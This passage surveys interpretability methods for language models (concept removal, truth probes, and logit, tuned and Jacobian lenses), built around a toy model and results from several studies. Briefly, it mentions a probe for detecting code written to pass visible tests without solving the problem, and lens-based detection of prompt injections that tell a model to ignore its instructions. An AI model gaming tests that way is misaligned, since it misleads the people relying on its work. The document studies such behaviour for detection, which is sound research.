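Even a precise method for removing a concept also deletes any other features that its classifier relies on to detect that concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) made conditions as favourable as possible for learning only the target concept, but the trained probe still gave some weight to other features.

Complete removal is difficult because most removal methods are linear. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, all classes have the same average activation. Its method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. But the classes can still differ in other ways. If true statements sat at 2 and −2 along some direction and false ones at 0.5 and −0.5, both averages would be zero. No linear probe could separate them, but two ReLU neurons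 could by measuring the distance from zero. Information may have survived removal in a similar way in BERT. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than before.

Canby and colleagues measure both requirements with validation probes, which they train on separate data. For the removal of a property with k possible values,

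completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P, U).

P is the validation probe's probabilities for the values after the removal, U is the uniform distribution over those values, and δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and U. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the shift in a validation probe's output for some other property to the largest possible shift. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an intervention that does nothing has low reliability despite its perfect selectivity.

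Suppose the validation probe in the three-number model adds a and b. After a researcher sets a to zero, the probe's score for a true statement is 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of "true". This is 0.23 away from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.23 = 0.54. Setting b to zero also gives 0.54, even though the model uses the information about truth in a and not in b. Completeness measures what can still be decoded, so it can show that a removal failed but can't identify which information the model uses.

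To compare methods, Canby and colleagues had five models complete sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They tried to remove or reverse the grammatical number of "boy", which determines the verb, without disturbing the number of "keys". INLP's best reliability in the final layer ranged from 0.11 on GPT-2 to 0.84 on Pythia-1.4B. The best nonlinear methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on every model except BERT, where a linear method that reverses the property scored highest, at 0.84. All methods lost selectivity as they became more complete. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports perfect completeness for its new method.

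The nonlinear methods train a small neural network as a probe, then adjust the activation until the probe predicts the opposite number. Attackers alter photographs in much the same way to make image classifiers mislabel them. Two probes trained on similar data may share a weakness, so an adjustment that changes one probe's prediction could also change the other's without changing what the model represents. The reliability score also doesn't measure whether the new activation resembles any natural one.

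### Truth directions

Some directions that probes find do affect a model's answers. In the best-known case, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" in the LLaMA-2 models. Marks and Tegmark first patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Some of the patches that shifted the model's verdict were on the statement's last word and the punctuation mark after it, so they looked for a representation of truth there.

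They compared logistic regression with a simpler method that subtracts the average activation of false statements from that of true ones. The two methods can find different directions even when both classify well. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds varying multiples of (1, 1) to both. Logistic regression can cancel the unrelated feature by scoring along (1, −1). This direction works well for classifying statements, but adding it to an activation would also change the unrelated feature. If the unrelated feature has the same average in both groups, the difference of averages is (2, 0), and adding that to a false statement's activation turns it into that of a true one.

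Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. The test statements were about the meanings of Spanish words, a subject absent from the probes' training data. In the results for LLaMA-2-13B below, 0 means that the model's true-or-false labels didn't change, and 1 means that it labeled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

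| Statements used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text, not factual | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
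| Likely and unlikely text, not factual | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction found from sentences about cities changed the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish vocabulary, which is the kind of transfer Joshi and colleagues ask for. The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown which direction had the larger effect. In the 70B model, the difference in effect was much smaller, and the logistic regression direction sometimes had the larger one.

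The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt that these directions represent truth rather than likelihood. The direction in that row came from text with no factual content and separates likely wording from unlikely wording. It classified truth poorly overall, but intervening with it still changed the answers substantially. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so the intervention can't fully separate the two. This is less of a problem for the direction from statements about cities and their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the statement false. Likely statements therefore tend to be false in the negated half of that training data, and the resulting direction had the strongest effect of all on the 13B model.

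Tracking whether statements are true could also help a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The truth of earlier statements therefore helped predict the next one. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

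### Breaking a truth probe into parts

In the three-number model, adding (2, 2, 0) to a false statement's activation changes the margin from −2 to 2. A researcher might conclude that the model uses the whole direction, although the change to b has no effect on the margin. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for this situation in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer factual questions with the wrong choice of "True" or "False", and examined a truth direction at layer 20 that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

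To break the direction into parts, they used an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each activation from a few of its 16,384 latents. If latent i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents by the size of w · dᵢ, the weight the probe gives each one, and separately by how much a small change in fᵢ would alter the model's margin between "True" and "False". If a, b and c were latents in the three-number model, the probe's weights would be 1, 1 and 0, while the margin's sensitivities to them would be 2, 0 and 0.

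The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents, although chance would give fewer than one, and the proportion was similar for the top 16, 50 and 200. Tiwari and colleagues then deleted latents by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Deleting latents that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements with 16 latents and 27% with 54. The rate was 6% for latents that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the deletions had not made its output incoherent. Deleting the probe-only latents shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones.

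The contrast between 27% and 6% overstates the effect. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the order was the same but the gap was much narrower, with rates of 12.2% for shared latents, 8.5% for probe-only ones and 1% for random ones.

The deletions also did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but the "True" answers also changed at a higher rate (12%) than the "False" ones (4%). The shared latents apparently push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true.

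Deleting the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the study doesn't show that the model ignores what the probe found. But more than four-fifths of the answers stayed the same, even though that direction separates truth from falsehood almost perfectly. Deleting 54 shared latents changed more answers than deleting the probe direction, which is possible because each latent also has a component outside that direction. Some of the latents' effect may therefore be unrelated to what the probe measures.

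A latent's contribution to the probe's score is its weight times its activation strength, so a latent with a large weight contributes little if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents by their actual contributions, deleting them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared latents. Those latents also shifted the probe's score the most. The probe was thus a useful guide to which latents mattered once the researchers took activity into account. Ranking by weights alone failed, and ranking by the model's sensitivity alone did no better, with 5.4% of answers changed.

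All of these figures come from one model, one layer and one task. They also depend on the SAE, since a different one might split the same direction into other latents. An SAE can also leave out most of what a probe reads. Tiwari and colleagues used a probe on Qwen3-8B to detect code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's reconstruction of the activations preserved only 26% of the probe's margin. Deleting the latents that the probe weighted most changed about a third of its decisions when it read the reconstruction, but almost none when it read the original activations.

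## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens turn a middle layer into words?

Unlike a probe, a lens needs no labelled examples and no question chosen in advance, because the model's own vocabulary supplies the possible answers.

The simplest version is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally applies its final normalisation (a rescaling step) and its unembedding W_U only after the last layer. The logit lens applies both to an activation h from an earlier layer:

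logits = W_U norm(h).

The model's final state is h plus everything the remaining layers add. The logit lens amounts to setting those additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

A model could rotate its activations at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the logit lens would then return gibberish. Two facts about transformers make such rotations unlikely. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a layer that adds little leaves the existing coordinates largely unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B works in small steps. When they removed its 32 layers one at a time, only removing the first did much damage. At every layer, the update also pointed slightly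 towards a lower prediction error at least 95% of the time.

### What the readings look like

The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and nostalgebraist read off the top token at each one as the model processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess completed the last word as "autoreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "autoregressive". After "175", an early guess was "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma (the actual next word was "billion"). The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense. The next layers tended to give words of the right grammatical type, and by the middle of the network the model's eventual answer was usually among the top candidates.

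Some answers appear much later. In another prompt, the first sentence explained what people sometimes mean "when people say plasma", and the second began "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but at the final position the word ranked low until the last few layers. At the word's first occurrence, though, "plasma" stayed unusually high in the rankings from layer to layer. The model may have kept the word there and copied it to the final position only in the last few layers. Someone who read only the final position would have missed the evidence for this.

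### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works less well on several other model families than on GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a modified lens that runs the model's last layer before the unembedding. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, whereas GPT-2's readings almost never resembled the input.

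The logit lens is also biased, meaning that it gives some tokens too much probability on average across a whole dataset. Belrose and colleagues measured the bias by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same tokens. In words, it is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode tokens drawn from a distribution p with a code designed for another distribution q:

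KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v) / q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If the three-number model gives "True" a probability of 88% and a lens gives each answer 50%, it is 0.47 bits.

For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average distribution was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits. The lens's bias is so large that a token's probability can rise or fall from layer to layer because the bias is changing, even if the model has computed nothing new about the text.

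Belrose and colleagues trace these problems to a mismatch between the coordinates of different layers. A few of the numbers in an activation vary far more than the rest, and these outliers are unevenly distributed across layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. Even with the outliers removed, the way the numbers vary together changes steadily with depth, and it often changes sharply at the final layer, whose format the unembedding is trained to decode.

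### Training a translator for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for this mismatch by adding an affine map, a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector. Each layer ℓ has its own map, called a translator:

logits = W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ).

The vector b_ℓ represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues ran ordinary text through the model with its own parameters fixed, and adjusted A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's. Each translator began as the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, so the tuned lens was initially the same as the logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took less than an hour on eight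 GPUs.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the next word in the text, so if the model is about to make a mistake, the lens should predict that mistake. Belrose and colleagues argue that this training doesn't reward the lens for learning anything the model hasn't learned. But the lens can learn to predict what later layers will compute, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which introduces the Jacobian lens as an alternative, reports that tuned-lens readings tend to "skip to the answer".

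The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens did across the Pythia, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT models, and its bias was much lower. The translators also support the explanation that coordinates drift. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss, and the loss tended to be larger when the two layers' numbers varied in less similar patterns (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78). Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, and did about as well on chat data as translators trained on Vicuna.

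Belrose and colleagues also tried using the readings to detect prompt injections, which are inserted text that tells a model to ignore its instructions. They passed the probability of each possible answer at every layer of Pythia 12B to a standard outlier detector. On the BoolQ dataset, one detector had an AUROC of 1.00 with tuned-lens readings and 0.61 with logit-lens readings. But a detector that used activations from a single middle layer, without any lens, also scored 1.00 on BoolQ. The tuned lens clearly beat it on only one of nine tasks.

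An early reading that better predicts the final output isn't necessarily a faithful account of its layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four models and found that common tokens dominate the early readings. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third in the final output. Roughly 80% of these early predictions later changed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and then refines them.

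The lens's training could also explain why it reads out common words. When an activation contains little information about the next token, the lens achieves the lowest loss by predicting the model's average output, in which common words dominate. Gupta and colleagues tested the lens further and concluded that the readings do reflect the information in early layers. Even so, a reading of "the" could mean only that the activation contains little information about the next token, not that the layer represents "the" as a candidate.

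Gupta and colleagues also found that, on multiple-choice questions, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) rise to the top of the lens's ranking before the model's choice among them appears. An intervention supports this. They took activations from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and patched them into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter after patches at early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after patches beyond a certain depth. This change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first placed all the valid options at the top.

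### Do the lens and the model depend on the same directions?

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that most influence the tuned lens's output also influence the model's. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output the most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced the activation's value along it with its average over the dataset. They then removed each direction from the model's own activations and measured how much the final output changed.

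At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. Part of the correlation may arise simply because removing a direction along which activations vary widely makes a bigger change to the input of both the lens and the model.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of an activation lying along the lens's ten most important directions with the same part from another text, then compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's probabilities. The changes matched better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Both tests measure a lens's general behaviour over many texts, so they don't show whether the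 model uses a particular word in a particular reading.

### Both lenses on the three-number model

The three-number model's unembedding reads the second coordinate, which holds b in the middle layer. The logit lens therefore gives "True" a logit of b and "False" a logit of −b, for a margin of 2b. Since a and b always agree, this equals the model's final margin of 2a for every statement. The lens gets the right answer from a value that later layers overwrite without using. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token and that information the model relies on may not appear as a top-ranked token.

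Training doesn't help here. Suppose a translator puts sa + (1 − s)b into the second coordinate. For every natural statement this equals a, whatever the value of s, so the lens reproduces the final distribution perfectly and the KL divergence is zero. The loss can't distinguish a lens that reads a from one that reads b. A translator that starts as the identity has s = 0 and a loss of zero, so training has no reason to change it, and the tuned lens remains identical to the logit lens. Only an intervention separates the possibilities:

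| Middle state of a true statement | Logit lens margin (s = 0) | Tuned lens margin, s = ½ | Tuned lens margin, s = 1 | Model's final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a set to zero | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b set to zero | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The test on Pythia 410M would detect this error, because removing b changes the logit lens's output by 0.47 bits but doesn't change the model's output. Belrose and colleagues looked for this combination and didn't find it.

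Training does help when the answer is in a coordinate that the logit lens doesn't read. If b were a coin toss unrelated to truth, the logit lens would be right half the time. The tuned lens could lower its loss only by reading a, so it would end up with s = 1.

### When tuning makes the readings worse

Whether a tuned lens is better depends on what a researcher wants to learn from the words. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied language models that accept images. In these models, an image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector, and a small trained network converts that vector into one that the language model can process like a token. Krojer and colleagues wanted to know whether the language model's activations at the positions of these image vectors correspond to words that describe the picture.

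Their own method, LatentLens, doesn't use the unembedding. They ran about 3 million image captions through the language model and stored activations for words in context. For each image patch, the method finds the five stored activations closest in direction to the patch's activation and returns their words and captions. GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the five words related to the patch or the rest of the picture. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

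Across 15 models, LatentLens found relevant words for 68% of patches, compared with 24% for the logit lens. For four of the models, Krojer and colleagues also trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million image positions, following the original recipe closely. The figures below are the percentage of patches with a relevant word, averaged over layers.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
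|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

Tuning made the readings worse for three of the four. With OLMo-7B and CLIP, it helped in early layers, but the score fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. A likely reason is that a tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, and these models aren't trained to name what an image patch shows in their output at that patch. The lens could match that output and still return irrelevant words. This result doesn't contradict the findings of Belrose and colleagues, who measured how well the lens predicts the next token of a text.

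LatentLens has weaknesses too. In three ready-made models, it matched most image patches to the same few stored activations, whatever the picture showed, until Krojer and colleagues rescaled the activations. They also didn't test whether the words LatentLens returns affect what a model writes.

The choice of lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when open models can be used to explain closed ones, reports that replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 prompts had no significant effect on its results, though it describes this check as exploratory.

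### What a token's score is made of

The word "bug" can mean an insect or a software fault, but the unembedding has a single row of numbers for it. A high score for "bug" doesn't reveal which sense produced it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, split such scores into smaller parts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding instead of on activations, so that it rebuilds the row w for each token v from a few shared directions d:

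w_v = μ + Σ z_{v,i} d_i + r_v.

Here μ is the average row, z_{v,i} is the amount of direction i in the row for v, and r_v is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. If h′ is the state that a lens passes to the unembedding, the score for token A minus the score for token B is

h′ · (w_A − w_B) = Σ (z_{A,i} − z_{B,i})(h′ · d_i) + h′ · (r_A − r_B).

The average row cancels out, and each term in the sum is one direction's contribution. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The directions contributed 20.43 to that difference, and the leftover part contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from directions whose top tokens concern software defects.

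Across six models, the directions alone gave the right sign and an error below 50% for 72 to 81% of score differences, 9 to 17 percentage points more than the best simpler method. In new sentences containing words with several meanings, eight directions per meaning identified the intended meaning with 89.9% accuracy on Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 40.8% when He and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The method is less reliable for whole rankings. Replacing the unembedding of Gemma-4-E2B with the rebuilt version preserved the top token only 33% of the time. A different training run can also split the same score among different directions.

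He and colleagues used the method to study another weakness of trained lenses, their dependence on their training text. They used ridge regression to fit two lenses of a type related to the tuned lens, one on English and one on Chinese, and applied both to the same activations from Qwen3.5-9B. The top tokens differed for 94% of prompts at layer 24 and 24% at layer 29. Jacobian lenses had the same problem. When a Chinese prompt asked for the capital of the UK, the Jacobian lens fitted on English returned "London" and the one fitted on Chinese returned the Chinese word for London. English words read from a Chinese prompt are therefore poor evidence that the model is working in English. In the London example, the same direction contributed most to both scores, so the two readings had more in common than their top tokens suggested.

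The decomposition explains only the lens's score. In the three-number model, it would attribute the logit lens's entire margin to b, even though b has no effect on the output.

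## Do lens readings show intermediate steps or only the coming answer?

To work out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a person first has to think of a spider. A language model that answers "eight" straight away may also represent "spider" first, in its middle layers. A tuned lens is poorly suited to finding this step because it is trained to match the model's final output. If an activation contains "spider" and enough other information to predict "eight", returning "eight" gives the better match.

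That would explain why Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead on such prompts. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures how changes to an activation affect the model's later output.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each giving the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Here the inputs are the numbers in the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t. The outputs are the numbers in the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, t′. Later positions are included because attention can carry information forward to them. Software computes the slopes with one backward pass through the network for each output number.

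Because a transformer is nonlinear, the slopes differ from one text to another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average them over about a thousand passages of ordinary text, and over all source positions and later positions within each passage:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by that matrix and then proceeds like the logit lens:

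softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

In the three-number model, the later layers turn (a, b, c) into (0, a, c). A small increase in a raises the second final number by the same amount, an increase in c does the same to the third, and b has no effect. The rows of the Jacobian are therefore (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying this matrix by the middle state gives (0, a, c), so the lens reads a margin of 2a.

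| Lens | Map applied before the unembedding | Where the map comes from | Margin in the three-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Fixed in advance | 2b |
| Tuned lens | A_ℓ h + b_ℓ | Training to match the final output | 2(sa + (1 − s)b), for any s |
| Jacobian lens | J_ℓ h | Average slopes of the later layers | 2a |

Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens can tell a from b, because it measures the effect of changing each number separately.

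### Why it can show a step

The three-number model has no intermediate step, so it can't show why the lens would return "spider" instead of "eight". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, offers an explanation. Regression estimates what the final layer will contain, including whatever the later layers usually compute from the current activation. The Jacobian estimates what the model would become more likely to say, now or later, if a concept were slightly stronger in an arbitrary passage. Few passages are about how many legs a spider has, but many passages about spiders use the word "spider" again later, so averaging weakens the slopes towards "spider" less than those towards "eight".

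A theorem by Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, complicates this explanation. If activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then under mild conditions the average Jacobian of a function f is exactly the matrix that least-squares regression would find:

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

But the two methods can still differ in practice. The theorem treats the model's future states as a function of one activation, when they also depend on the activations at other positions. Regression attributes to h the effects of whatever usually accompanies it at those positions, while the Jacobian holds the other activations fixed. The formula also requires that no number in the activation be exactly predictable from the others, so it doesn't apply to the three-number model.

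*J-Space* (2026) gives a small demonstration on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, then showed "legs" and "claws".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more systematically in an appendix, using prompts with a known unspoken concept. The prompts included two-step factual questions, arithmetic, misspelled words and passages that suggest an idea without naming it. The Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens and much better than the tuned lens, and the review found this comparison persuasive. Most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens came from including later positions. Versions restricted to a single target position scored only slightly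 above the logit lens, although Gurnee and colleagues thought these versions gave clearer readings in earlier layers. The amount of text used for fitting mattered less, since a lens fitted on ten passages was almost as good as one fitted on a thousand.

The Jacobian lens also returns the answer once the model has worked it out. *MicroLens* (2026) reports a test in which Gemma 3 4B had to name the capital of the country where a landmark stands. At the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning, the Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 and the logit lens did so from layer 27. A word in a reading may therefore be a step or the answer, and the order in which words appear across layers helps show which it is. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens on Claude Opus 4.5 returned 21, then 42, then 49.

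### Swapping one concept for another

The lens also gives each vocabulary token a direction in the middle layer, which is the token's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues swapped two concepts by exchanging the amounts of the concepts' directions in the activation and leaving the rest of it unchanged.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. After they swapped in a different concept, that concept was among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. They also took concept vectors that didn't come from the lens and split each into a part that could be rebuilt from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but using it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

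This test favours the lens because its directions are, by construction, the ones that tend to make a model say a word. Changing a conclusion is harder. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the question about webs changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6, although the researchers added nothing that directly represented the number. A swap of "France" for "China" changed answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials of this kind, the answer changed to fit the new concept 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong.

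Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers worked better than swapping the answer, which supports a real intermediate step. A simpler explanation would be that the directions for "France" and "Paris" are related in the same way as those for "China" and "Beijing", so that changing the country also pushes the model directly towards the other capital. But in that case, swapping the answer should have worked at least as well.

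Some information affects Claude's output without passing through the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens directions to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access in humans, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache examine this comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

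In at least one task, the lens directions missed the causal signal. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that swapping whole activations reduced a model's acceptance rate from 46.7% to zero. Swapping only the part that lens directions could rebuild left the rate between 45% and 46.7%, even with 200 directions, while swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero. At the same position, the lens had returned words that suited the task, such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", but the part of the activation that produced them didn't drive the decision. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats lens readings as descriptions, not as evidence that the model uses the information.

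### Replications

The outside reviewer and two colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 passages. They reproduced the results on foreign-language prompts and misspelled words but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. Swapping a concept before the model reported it had a weak positive effect. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, the reverse of the result on Claude. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs with related directions, such as France and Paris. The results on those questions therefore don't show that Qwen relied on an intermediate step.

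*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) repeated the causal tests on the same model, using a lens fitted on 1,000 passages.

| Test | Claude, original study | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| New concept reaches the top five outputs after a swap | 59–88% | 69% |
| Answer changes after a swap of the intermediate concept in a two-step question | 54–70% | 52% |
| Swapped concept changes answers to several kinds of question | 40% | 42% |
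| Model reports a concept that researchers added to its activations | Most trials | Never |
| Words from a memorised list that the lens can find | About 25 | 0.7 |

The swaps had similar effects in both models. As a check, Wang and Reid also deleted the lens direction for a concept that the answer depended on. Qwen kept 72% of its correct answers, compared with 100% when they deleted the direction for an unrelated word, so the effect was specific to the concept. When they deleted the direction for the answer itself, Qwen kept 53%.

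The low word count is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how the words are extracted. A different extraction method raised it to 2.0 on the same activations, so the count can't directly measure how much information Qwen retains.

An independent test on GPT-2 was less favourable to the Jacobian lens. It measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would eventually predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and fitting the Jacobian lens on more text made almost no difference. This measure is a poor guide to whether a lens can show unspoken steps. In Qwen, Wang and Reid found that activations carried across 39 layers by the average Jacobian gave the model's final top token only 2% of the time, yet the unspoken step "Italy" could still be recovered when the question was about the currency of the country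 shaped like a boot. The GPT-2 test is still some evidence against the Jacobian lens, because that lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to its purpose. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 models.

### What averaging leaves out

An average of slopes is informative only if the slopes agree. Suppose the later layers of the three-number model copied *a* into the second coordinate in half of all passages, and −*a* in the other half because those passages asked for a false answer. The slope would be 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, so the average would be zero. The Jacobian lens would give a margin of zero for every statement, although *a* alone determined every answer.

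Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion for transformers in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They show that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer and have similar effects across token positions and contexts. A concept that only one specialised part of the model uses might not meet these conditions but could still affect an answer.

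Wang and Reid argue that the lens also misses concepts that a model represents but isn't currently using. They asked models to think of an absent concept, and the lens ranked it no higher than unrelated concepts. But because a lens is a fixed matrix computed from other passages, it should still detect an unused concept if the model stores it along the direction that usually leads to the word. The failure could mean that the models store unused concepts in another form, or that they never represented the concept at all.

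Averaging over positions also makes the lens depend heavily on what the model is about to say next, although the lens is meant to capture anything the model might say later. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. In many of these pairs, the source and target were the same position or close together. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

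Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs. The intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. The average rose from 40.1 to 48.4 for foreign-language prompts but fell from 16.6 to 16.4 for two-step questions, the clearest test of intermediate reasoning. The count also includes any places where the lens returns the concept but the model doesn't represent it.

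### One token at a time

Each direction in the lens corresponds to a single vocabulary token, so a phrase of several tokens has no direction of its own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "black hole", which shares the token "black" with "black coffee". Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't distinguish the phrase, because "hole black" would have the same average. Gurnee and colleagues proposed two extensions for longer phrases, but one needs a list of concepts in advance and the other requires training additional models.

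The model's vocabulary therefore limits what a researcher can find with a lens. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and the reviewer's team found tokens meaning "what does it mean" in lens readings on puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, though the team considers this result preliminary. An English-based vocabulary might have no token for the same state.

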